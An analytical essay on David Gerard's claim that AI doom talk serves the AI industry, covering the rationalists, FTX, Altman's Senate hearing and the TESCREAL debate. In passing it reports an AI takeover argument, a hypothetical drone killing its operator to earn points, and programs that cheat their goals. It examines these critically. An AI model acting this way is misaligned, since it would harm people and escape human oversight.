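# David Gerard's argument that AI doom talk serves the AI industry

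## Who David Gerard is and whom he argues against

David Gerard (born 1967) is an Australian systems administrator and writer who became known as a critic of cryptocurrency and later turned to artificial intelligence. He argues that public warnings about AI wiping out humanity make the technology look more powerful than it is and help the companies that sell it win money and favourable rules. He set this out in a June 2023 article with the journalist Amy Castor.

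The people Gerard argues against talk about existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and about the stronger systems that might follow it. "Doom talk" means public warnings that advanced AI may wipe out humanity, and critics call people who give such warnings "doomers".

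Gerard wrote about Bitcoin before he turned to AI. His first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), compares the promises of cryptocurrency's promoters with what happened. He found that Bitcoin had not ended the misconduct people complain of in banks or lifted the poor out of poverty. He considered "smart contracts", programs that carry out a deal automatically on a blockchain, neither smart nor contracts. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) tells how Facebook tried to launch its own currency and how central banks reacted. Gerard has also edited Wikipedia since its early days and was an administrator there until July 2025, when he resigned after other editors opened a petition for his recall. He is a prolific contributor to RationalWiki, a separate site that debunks and mocks pseudoscience and fringe ideas.

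Gerard currently writes Pivot to AI, a newsletter that he now also puts out as a video essay and a podcast. The page for Stilgherrian's podcast episode *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (2026) gives the newsletter's slogan as "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", a parody of a common reply to people who complain about chatbots.

The central figure among Gerard's opponents is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who has warned about superhuman machines for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on this danger, and founded LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning. Members of the community that grew up around his writing and the site call themselves rationalists. Effective altruism (EA) is a wider movement whose members try to do the most good they can with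 their money or effort. Many give to causes such as malaria charities and have little to do with AI. Others give priority to AI risk, and this part of the movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they start from the point that nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. Training starts with billions of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to produce better answers, and engineers cannot tell from the finished numbers what the system will do in new circumstances. Training therefore shapes outward behaviour and leaves the inner drives largely to chance. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced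 people who like sweetness and invented sucralose, which is sweet but not nourishing. Similarly, an AI that learned to win its trainers' approval might pursue something just as far from human welfare once it had more power than it had in training. It could harm people without hating them, as people clear orangutans' forests without bearing the animals any ill will. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose a conflict with such an AI because it can copy itself, think faster and work without rest. They do not claim to know how it would win, just as someone can be sure that a strong chess engine will beat a human without being able to name the moves. They conclude that humanity must stop before anyone builds such a system.

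### An old quarrel

Gerard knew the rationalists long before chatbots made AI a business story. He commented on LessWrong from 2010 to about 2014, mostly civilly, but grew steadily more hostile. He became closely associated with an episode from the summer of 2010, shortly before he joined. A user called Roko suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, because the prospect of punishment would push people today to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a monster that kills whoever sees it, because only people who had heard the argument would have anything to fear.

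Yudkowsky removed the post about Roko's basilisk and banned the subject for several years. Gerard says in *Ineffective altruism* (2023) that he wrote most of RationalWiki's article on it, and he describes the basilisk's victims as people who failed to give enough money to the cause. The rationalists have complained about the article ever since. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky banned the subject under a general policy against spreading potentially harmful information, and RationalWiki and other sites then spread the assumption that LessWrong's users had accepted the argument.

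The two sides disagree less about the facts than their heated arguments suggest. A rationalist reply, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, puts much of the blame on LessWrong's moderators, because the ban left users little chance to say what they thought. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's denial that he ever expected a friendly AI to torture anyone for not helping, and his admission that removing the post was "a huge mistake". The affair is good evidence of clumsy moderation, but we can learn little from it about what rationalists believe about AI, and the argument of the 2025 book does not depend on it.

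The quarrel also reached Wikipedia, where Gerard edited articles on LessWrong and on Scott Siskind. Siskind is a psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander, and many rationalists read him as closely as they read Yudkowsky. Other editors objected that a declared opponent should not write about Siskind. Gerard denied that he had a conflict of interest and asked them to point to edits that proved one. The community decided against him, and Wikipedia's editing restrictions list a ban, dated 7 March 2021, on his editing content related to Siskind, "broadly construed". The entry names no other rationalist subject.

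Gerard writes about the rationalists as a party to a long dispute with them, so his factual statements about them are worth checking. This doesn't affect his argument about the AI industry.

### The essay of February 2023

*Ineffective altruism* appeared three months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda, belonged to the same circles. Gerard says the movement had become annoyingly on-topic for a blog about cryptocurrency.

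Gerard first concedes that the philosopher Peter Singer had a fair idea in 1972, when he argued that people should help strangers far away just as they help those nearby. Gerard thinks most of his readers should act on it more than they do. He says several times that effective altruism has many good people who work very hard. He also repeats press reports of abuse in the movement and accuses it of tolerating scientific racists who have money or old friends there. But he objects mainly to the movement's structure, writing that it formed as "multiple disparate movements in a trenchcoat", like children on each other's shoulders who pass for one adult. Most of the groups wanted ordinary charity to achieve more per dollar, but the rationalists, who wanted to prevent an AI apocalypse, more or less took over.

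Gerard explains the takeover by saying that the AI people did the hard organisational work, so the others could not dismiss them, however embarrassing they found them. This is plausible, but he supports it with a link to a 2015 Vox article and gives no figures for how the movement divided its money or staff between causes. Without those figures, a reader cannot easily tell whether the AI people took over the movement or were a loud, well-organised minority.

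Gerard also says that Yudkowsky came up with the name "effective altruism". William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found the movement, gives a different account in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014). In 2011 two Oxford groups, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, needed a joint name to register as a charity and hire staff. They drew up a shortlist of fifteen, including "High Impact Alliance" and "Big Visions Network", and voted on 5 December. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. MacAskill lists seventeen voters, as far as he can remember, and Yudkowsky is not among them. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) also gives the number of participants as seventeen, but dates the vote to 3 December. The name did not catch on immediately. In *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) Jeff Kaufman, an early supporter, still leaned towards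 "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013 he noted that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

Gerard's version has some basis. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" four years before the vote, in *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), a post on why people's sympathy fails to grow with the number of victims. A reader pointed this out in a comment on MacAskill's history and added that several of the Oxford people, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had read LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied that calling him the coiner "might be giving me too much credit". Another reader found an older use in a January 2003 page on the wiki of SL4, a forum for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. Its writer thought that working to bring that about was the most effective altruism of all. So the words circulated early among people preoccupied with superhuman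 AI, but Gerard's sentence is wrong as it stands because the movement took its name from a vote in which Yudkowsky had no part.

The rest of the essay asks who profits from AI risk, a question Gerard also asks about cryptocurrency, where people who already hold a coin profit when others come to believe in it. The rationalists' message, in his unkind summary, is that the apocalypse is close and that you must give them everything you have. The investor Peter Thiel was a substantial funder of MIRI up to 2016. Its largest individual donor in the years before the essay was Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Ben Delo of the exchange BitMEX was another enthusiast. In Gerard's view, the donations support a place where mathematicians do very little and occasionally publish a paper. He considers the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children,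 a more effective charity.

He applies the test to FTX's money too. Lightcone Infrastructure, an FTX grantee, describes its work in terms of humanity's survival and its future among the galaxies; Gerard observes that the work consists of writing and hosting LessWrong's forum software. Protect Our Future, the main public vehicle for Bankman-Fried's political donations, listed its causes as pandemic prevention and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Gerard says that it spent its money trying to get pro-cryptocurrency candidates into safe Democratic seats, and he credits effective altruists themselves with looking into it. This example is the closest to his work on Bitcoin, because he can compare the declared purpose with the actual spending.

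Gerard's method of asking who funds a warning and what they gain reveals less about MIRI. Buterin holds no coin that rises in price when people fear AI, and Gerard does not say what Thiel or Delo stood to gain. MIRI's staff draw salaries, but so do staff at other charities. Knowing who pays for a warning also does not settle whether it is true, in this case or any other. Gerard would have to address the reasoning to do that, but he calls LessWrong's ideas "frankly bizarre" and writes that he will not attempt to explain them. Yudkowsky and Soares's book would not come out for more than two years, but Yudkowsky had been publishing the substance of it since the 2000s.

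Gerard thinks FTX's relationship with effective altruism is best seen as affinity fraud, in which a swindler wins a group's trust by being, or seeming to be, a member. He says Bankman-Fried and Ellison worked hard to promote FTX among effective altruists, and that the sincere ones were cheated as badly as any of the exchange's creditors. Programmes lost their funding overnight, and people who had already spent their grants had to fear that John Jay Ray III, who was running the bankruptcy, would claw the money back. Gerard has less sympathy for the leadership. He points out that the Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees reviewed allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda dating back to 2018 and took no action.

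The label "affinity fraud" fits loosely, because victims of affinity fraud usually hand over their savings, whereas most of the harm Gerard lists fell on people who had received money from FTX and were counting on more. In return, they gave Bankman-Fried a good reputation. Gerard also describes Bankman-Fried as an active participant in the rationalist subculture, so he may have believed in the cause and stolen anyway.

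In *Ineffective altruism*, the money comes mostly from rich men in cryptocurrency and goes to rationalists, their institutes and a few politicians. AI companies play no part, and Gerard does not yet suggest that anyone who sells AI profits from the fear of it. He and Castor made that charge four months later.

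## Gerard's case that doom talk works as advertising and lobbying

Castor and Gerard published their first joint article on AI on 3 June 2023, six months after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. They had noticed that many people who used to promote cryptocurrency were now promoting AI, and they called it "the same grift". They joke and change the subject often, so a reader has to piece the argument together. At its strongest it has six premises:

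1. Chatbots are autocomplete on a huge scale. They produce text that statistically follows from earlier text, with no notion of whether it is true.
2. An AI takeover is "not impossible", but present technology is nowhere near it.
3. The doom scenarios come from science fiction, usually from stories about slave revolts with robots in place of the slaves.
4. A seller who calls a product dangerous enough to end humanity also tells buyers and investors that it is extraordinarily powerful.
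5. People who worry about a future catastrophe pay less attention to what AI companies do to workers now, and to problems such as climate change.
6. Frightened governments write rules that large companies can live with and smaller ones cannot.

Castor and Gerard use the first three premises to try to show that the warnings are wrong, and the other three to try to show that they are useful to the industry. Either claim could be true without the other, because a warning's accuracy doesn't determine whether it attracts investors or helps sell anything.

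OpenAI largely accepts the first premise. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, compares the company's models to the autocomplete on a smartphone, "but on a much larger and more complex scale". The dispute is over what follows. A program gets better at predicting the next word by picking up whatever patterns help, and calling it "autocomplete" doesn't limit what those patterns can include. Castor and Gerard saw no reason to think that more data would make such a program think like a person. Later in 2023, they wrote in their article series *Pivot to AI* that the technology was "running out of steam". The second premise has held up poorly, because AI systems have since gone far beyond the chatbots they were describing.

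The third premise adds little to the first two. Castor and Gerard trace the scenarios to the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) and arguably to *Frankenstein* (1818), but a danger that appears in fiction can still be real. The slave revolt also poorly matches what the people giving the warnings expect. In two 2015 blog posts, which a LessWrong user copied in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman thought a superhuman machine was more likely to kill people out of indifference, as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their orangutan example.

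Castor and Gerard support the fourth premise with a joke from a man called Chris Martin, who thought that talk of existential risk had "the stink of marketing". He imagined Ronald McDonald telling people that he has a bunker in New Zealand because the next burger might be so delicious that society collapses. Castor and Gerard argue that venture capitalists would want such marketing. These investors put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2023. They make their money by selling startups on, and a good story helps them do that even if the product doesn't work. This is a sensible explanation of why investors exaggerate, but Castor and Gerard name no investor or customer who paid because AI sounded frightening. They also admit that they can't tell whether the venture capitalists believe their own pitch.

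Castor and Gerard have better examples of harm to workers. The managers of a US eating disorders helpline replaced its staff with a chatbot four days after the staff unionised, and the chatbot gave callers damaging advice. Film and television writers were on strike, partly because they expected studios to have a chatbot write bad scripts and then pay writers less to fix them. AI doesn't have to work well to do harm in either case, so Castor and Gerard can call the technology feeble and still say it hurts people.

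### Altman before the Senate

Castor and Gerard's main example is Altman's appearance before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. They say he told the senators that his "autocomplete system with a gigantic dictionary" put the human race at risk, and that they should license large providers such as OpenAI.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that the hearing went differently. It was the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who brought up extinction. He quoted Altman's statement, from the 2015 posts, that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That statement was about machines that did not yet exist. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and called GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist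 and industry critic who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but he never told the senators that ChatGPT could wipe out humanity.

He did ask for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape the company's control, and independent experts would audit the results. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for when AI approached AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. He also wanted to spare small companies, researchers and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and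 said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google".

Castor and Gerard say that Altman wanted "a regulatory moat around his business". In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out. Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms instead of the public, can create such a moat. But a rule meant only to improve safety can also create one if only rich companies can afford to comply, and capture doesn't always create one, since a captured regulator may leave the whole industry alone.

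At the hearing, Marcus also called regulatory capture a risk and warned that heavy burdens could keep out "the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that the interests an agency is supposed to regulate usually end up controlling it, and he proposed letting victims sue the companies instead.

Altman's exemptions mean that licensing would protect OpenAI from fewer competitors than Castor and Gerard suggest. A startup with a modest model would need no licence unless it grew enough to compete with OpenAI's best systems, though that is where OpenAI would most want to avoid competition. But cost already keeps most companies from competing at that level, and it is a bigger barrier than a licence would have been. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required, and he saw some advantage in having fewer companies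 to watch. The industry also wasn't united behind licensing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, at first rejected a new agency and wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI.

The hearing also counts against the fifth premise, because if Altman was trying to distract the senators with talk of the apocalypse, he largely failed. They asked about elections, jobs, songwriters' copyright, local newspapers, privacy and children. Towards the end Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", and Altman said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current ones.

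### The rules OpenAI resisted in Europe

Castor and Gerard have a stronger case on Europe. On 24 May, eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, a law then in draft. Castor and Gerard report this as a threat to pull out unless the EU regulated OpenAI the way he wanted. They leave out that he had promised to try to comply first, and that he withdrew the threat two days later, as DW reported in *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

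They think Altman objected because the European rules dealt with things AI companies were really doing wrong. Some evidence supports this. The draft would have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to build their systems, according to a Reuters story that Rappler carried, and Altman called the draft "over-regulating".

The best evidence for their view, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), came out on 20 June, too late for the article. Documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission showed that OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself "a high-risk system". That label would have brought strict duties, such as human oversight and traceability. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter rules too. OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment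 that would have put the label on systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request.

So OpenAI wanted strict rules for machines that did not exist and lighter ones for the machines it was selling. This fits the sixth premise, but it doesn't show that doom talk made the lobbying effective. If the lobbying in Brussels won these concessions, it did so by reassuring officials, two months before the release of ChatGPT, that OpenAI's products were safe enough. Someone who sincerely believed that GPT-3 was harmless and AGI deadly would also have asked for much the same rules as Altman did.

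### The Statement on AI Risk

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence that Altman promoted. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Castor and Gerard write that CAIS got about 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They add that Altman had largely funded Asana, Moskovitz's later company. They conclude that the letter came from "the same small group of tech funders", who want people to worry about science fiction instead of the damage their businesses do.

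They are right about the main funder. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5,160,000 grant to CAIS in November 2022, and two more grants followed before the statement appeared. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists $1,433,000 for February 2023 (*Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, 2023) and $4,025,729 for April (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, 2023). The 90% figure is harder to confirm. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which adds up grants from US tax filings, attributes $9.2 million of the $13.0 million recorded for 2023 and 2024 to Good Ventures, or about 70%. Those filings cover a slightly different period and do not include every donor.

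But Castor and Gerard do not explain how Moskovitz, who made his money from Facebook and office software, would profit from a fear of extinction. Altman's investment in Asana also gives him no say over a charity that Asana's founder supports. In October 2023 the foundation gave CAIS an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). Funders stop giving for many reasons, but it would be odd for these funders to drop CAIS so soon if its statement had helped their businesses so much.

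The statement also proposes no rules, so it doesn't protect any company from competitors. It fits the fourth premise better, because the head of an AI company was promoting a sentence that ranked his field's technology with nuclear war.

### The drone that killed its operator

The same article describes a frightening story that spread the week the article appeared. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, had told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. Vice ran the story under a headline about a drone going rogue.

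None of it had happened. According to Castor and Gerard, Vice added three corrections and changed the headline, and the conference's organisers explained that the colonel had been describing a thought experiment. They think the press was ready to believe him because Yudkowsky had published an article on AI doom in TIME in March.

The story supports their point about science fiction, since readers already knew the plot. But it is weak evidence that the industry profits from fear. An air force officer told the story and journalists spread it. Edouard Harris, whom Castor and Gerard describe as another "AI safety" man, explained to Yudkowsky that nobody had trained a model.

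They also say that the scenario makes no sense, because nobody would program an AI that way. A reader who mostly agreed with them objected in the comments, citing a long list of programs that met their goals by cheating, including one that learned to crash a computer game to avoid losing. The reader assumed that somebody would notice such behaviour during training and not put the drone into service. That is a reasonable hope, but anyone who relies on it accepts that programmers can set a goal badly by accident.

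### Believers and beneficiaries

Castor and Gerard call Yudkowsky "completely sincere" rather than a charlatan, and add that this may be scarier. They also count Bankman-Fried and Ellison of FTX among the true believers. Their argument therefore doesn't require a conspiracy, only that somebody benefits. Yudkowsky can believe everything he says while a company repeats his warnings when they help and ignores them when they don't.

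They are less consistent about Altman. In June they called his doom talk "entirely vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. But they mocked him in the same article for boasting about the guns, gold and gas masks he kept in case of disasters, including an attack by AI. This suggests that he took the danger seriously. He called for regulation and a new agency in posts from 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he cannot have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT. A suspicious reader might reply that he also asked for "lots of funding" for groups that complied with the rules, especially those doing safety research, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Marcus, a critic of the company, told the Senate that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

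Believers in AI doom soon seemed to act against OpenAI's commercial interest. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and on 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Castor and Gerard, in *Pivot to AI*, suspected that "AI doom cultists" had removed him "for not being enough of a cultist". By now they were describing Altman as a doomer too, but a milder one. Of the directors who stayed, they described Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, as close to Yudkowsky's ideas, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley as effective altruists. Adam D'Angelo did not fit this explanation, so they presumed that Sutskever had persuaded him.

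Castor and Gerard presented this as a guess. An OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety and came from a breakdown in communication. Within days there was also reason to doubt their list of believers, which included Mira Murati, the interim chief executive. She and Sutskever both signed a letter in which about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back.

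If the guess is right, the episode fits the milder version of their argument and counts against the stronger one. People who used doom talk only as advertising would not have dismissed Altman, who raised the money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the decision one minute before the public did, and its shares immediately fell by 2%. So sincere belief can hurt the companies it is supposed to serve. But the investors got their way. Altman was back within five days, and Castor and Gerard wrote that "Venture capital won". They had also predicted that, with a board friendly to Altman, no business or government would take OpenAI's statements about safety seriously any more. On that view, the believers had been giving the company credibility, which they could do only by being sincere.

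### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already described the general form of the fourth premise. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A blog post, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, quotes him at length. Promoters announce that a technology will soon transform society. The critics he describes accept that claim but predict dangers instead of benefits, as if they had taken startups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". He includes academics, who have won grants since the 1990s for studying the risks of successive new technologies.

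Castor and Gerard do not use Vinsel's term in their June article, but the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to AI doom. Vinsel was mainly describing critics who borrow a salesman's claims. Altman is an unusual case because he makes both the sales claims and the warnings himself.

Calling criticism "criti-hype" also assumes that the sales claims are false. If a technology can do what its makers promise, a critic who believes them and points out the dangers is right. Gerard therefore cannot use the label to show that AI is weak, and has to establish that separately with his first two premises.

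Vinsel made an argument similar to the fifth premise in 2024. As NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports, he complained that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect whatever is hurting people now. The helpline workers and striking writers that Castor and Gerard write about are the kind of subject he wanted scholars to study.

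Gerard has continued to compare AI to cryptocurrency. As a guest on the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy, he discussed the AI bubble as a scam that venture capitalists fund, like crypto before it.

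## The TESCREAL label and the dispute over it

Castor and Gerard argue that sincere warnings can help AI companies, but they don't explain why the people who fear AGI and the people who build it so often come from the same circles. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attribute this overlap to a set of ideas that both groups inherited. Torres and Gebru call it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven overlapping ideologies.

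Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Gebru, who says she lost her job at Google over her concerns about language models, founded the research institute DAIR. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, they recalled that the term TESCREAL came about while they were writing a paper on the ideas behind AGI. The leading figures in AGI had ties to so many movements that listing them each time became unmanageable. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had taken part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

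In June 2023 Torres explained the seven parts to general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves, for example to live forever or become far more intelligent.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s. Torres adds in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that it was very libertarian and had Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on its reading list.
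- Singularitarianism centres on the "singularity", the moment when technology starts to advance faster than people can understand, perhaps because an AI keeps improving itself.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, looks forward to people uploading their minds to computers and eventually re-engineering space and time.
- Rationalism is the outlook of the LessWrong community.
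- Effective altruism, in Torres's view, is what happens when rationalists turn to questions of ethics.
- Longtermism is the concern for people in the far future. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be at least 10^58 of them, living in computer simulations.

Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism", so four of the seven letters stand for roughly one idea. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities whose members can hold many different views about the future.

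### The paper of 2024

Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) that they drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. According to their paper, the rich men who subscribe to the ideologies or share their vision of the future include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Gerard also names several of them in his February 2023 essay or his June article with Castor.

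In the 2023 conversation, Gebru had already described how she thinks the money and the fear were connected. Musk and Thiel helped fund DeepMind, which set out to create AGI. After Google bought it, Musk and others founded OpenAI, again in the name of saving humanity. Some people then left OpenAI because they thought it was not committed enough to effective altruism, and started Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried. If she is right, fear not only advertised the industry's products but also gave people a reason to start new companies. Her account leaves out the founders' other motives, but it fits Altman, who wrote about the danger of superhuman machines in the year he co-founded OpenAI.

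The paper also traces the bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by influencing which people have children. Gebru and Torres distinguish an older eugenics, which needed many generations to change a population, from a newer kind that would change people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. They connect the two through the biologist Julian Huxley, who developed transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Globaia's summary, the state imposed the old eugenics and individuals would choose the new kind, though Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice.

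Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices have also survived. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, an American writer whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. After Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not take back the claim. This evidence about living people is stronger than the link to Huxley, because people can adopt an idea without sharing the motives of those who first had it. But even if every charge of racism is fair, that isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous or whether fear of it attracts investors.

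Third, Gebru and Torres call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In both, the machine is almost all-powerful, and its goals determine whether it solves humanity's problems or kills everyone. They think the pursuit of such a machine already does harm, because nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can also call itself an "AI safety" organisation while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. This is close to Castor and Gerard's claim that fear of a future catastrophe distracts people from what AI companies do now.

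### What the label adds to Gerard's argument

Gerard drew many of the same connections in 2023 without using the label TESCREAL. It does not appear in his February essay, his June and November articles with Castor, or a series of his forum posts from autumn 2025. In one post, about the social network Bluesky, he gives his own list of "rationalists, coiners, neoreactionaries and transphobes". "Coiners" are cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with something closer to a monarchy. He may have used the label elsewhere, but these texts give no reason to think he accepts Gebru and Torres's whole theory. Other critics, including Morris in *What is TESCREALism?*, have adopted the label.

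Torres sees the bundle as "a single entity extended across time", whereas Gerard thinks effective altruism is several different movements presented as one. He writes much more about who funds its members than about what they hope for.

Gebru and Torres's theory would nevertheless fill a gap in Gerard's argument, because he and Castor never settled whether Altman believed his own warnings. If Gebru and Torres are right, Altman could believe his warnings and still want to build AGI. Someone who expects AGI to bring either paradise or extinction has a strong reason to make sure the right people build it first, and running a successful company is one way to do that. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres writes that Altman signed up to have his brain preserved so that it could later be digitised, and that he cites Yudkowsky as a major reason for his interest in superintelligent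 AI. Yudkowsky could therefore be a source of both Altman's fear of AGI and his ambition to build it.

Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want to make money but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture". Gerard could accept this too. He then wouldn't have to find a financial motive behind every warning, but he would have to give up the suggestion that Altman's doom talk was merely a sales pitch.

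### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, thinks the label is useful up to a point. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard the two parties argue would notice how much they agree on, including that citizens should elect their leaders. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know about these shared assumptions will find their disagreement hard to follow.

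Brennan objects that Torres rarely distinguishes the premises of a debate from the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Torres defines a TESCREAList in two ways in the June 2023 article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. A rationalist who gives to malaria charities would meet the later definition without holding any view about immortality or space. In the 2023 conversation, Gebru conceded that the "REAL" part of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, doesn't have to be transhumanist. She thought the groups shared a wish to maximise some kind of value. But Torres replied that people can be transhumanists, effective altruists or even longtermists without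 being utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness or other value they produce. These accounts leave no single belief that all seven groups must share.

In the paper, Gebru and Torres answer part of this objection by arguing that the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone who works towards it holds them. This is reasonable, since a movement's founders can set its direction without converting everyone who joins later. But it makes the label a theory about influential people, so we can't use it to infer what an ordinary member believes.

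Brennan and Torres also disagree about where the fear of AI comes from. Torres traces it largely to longtermism. Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of 10^52 digital lives in the future, a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth far more than a billion human lives. Torres worries that people who reason this way could justify almost any sacrifice now. Brennan replies that philosophers often treat such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't rely on tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years has enough reason to worry without considering future generations.

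Brennan has the better of this exchange, as Gebru's own examples help to show. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, were not part of the bundle but came to fear AI, and she suspects that people in the bundle influenced them. She mentions that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI, and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. Bengio and Hinton may have heard the argument through these contacts, but that doesn't explain why they found it convincing.

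Other parts of Brennan's essay are weaker. Brennan mostly answers Torres's popular articles and doesn't address the charge about eugenics or Gebru's complaints about the treatment of workers. Brennan also spends much of the essay attacking Torres's politics, including Torres's call to slow or stop technological innovation, which Brennan says would lead to the deaths of people who depend on ventilators. This criticism of Torres may be fair, but it doesn't show that the label is inaccurate.

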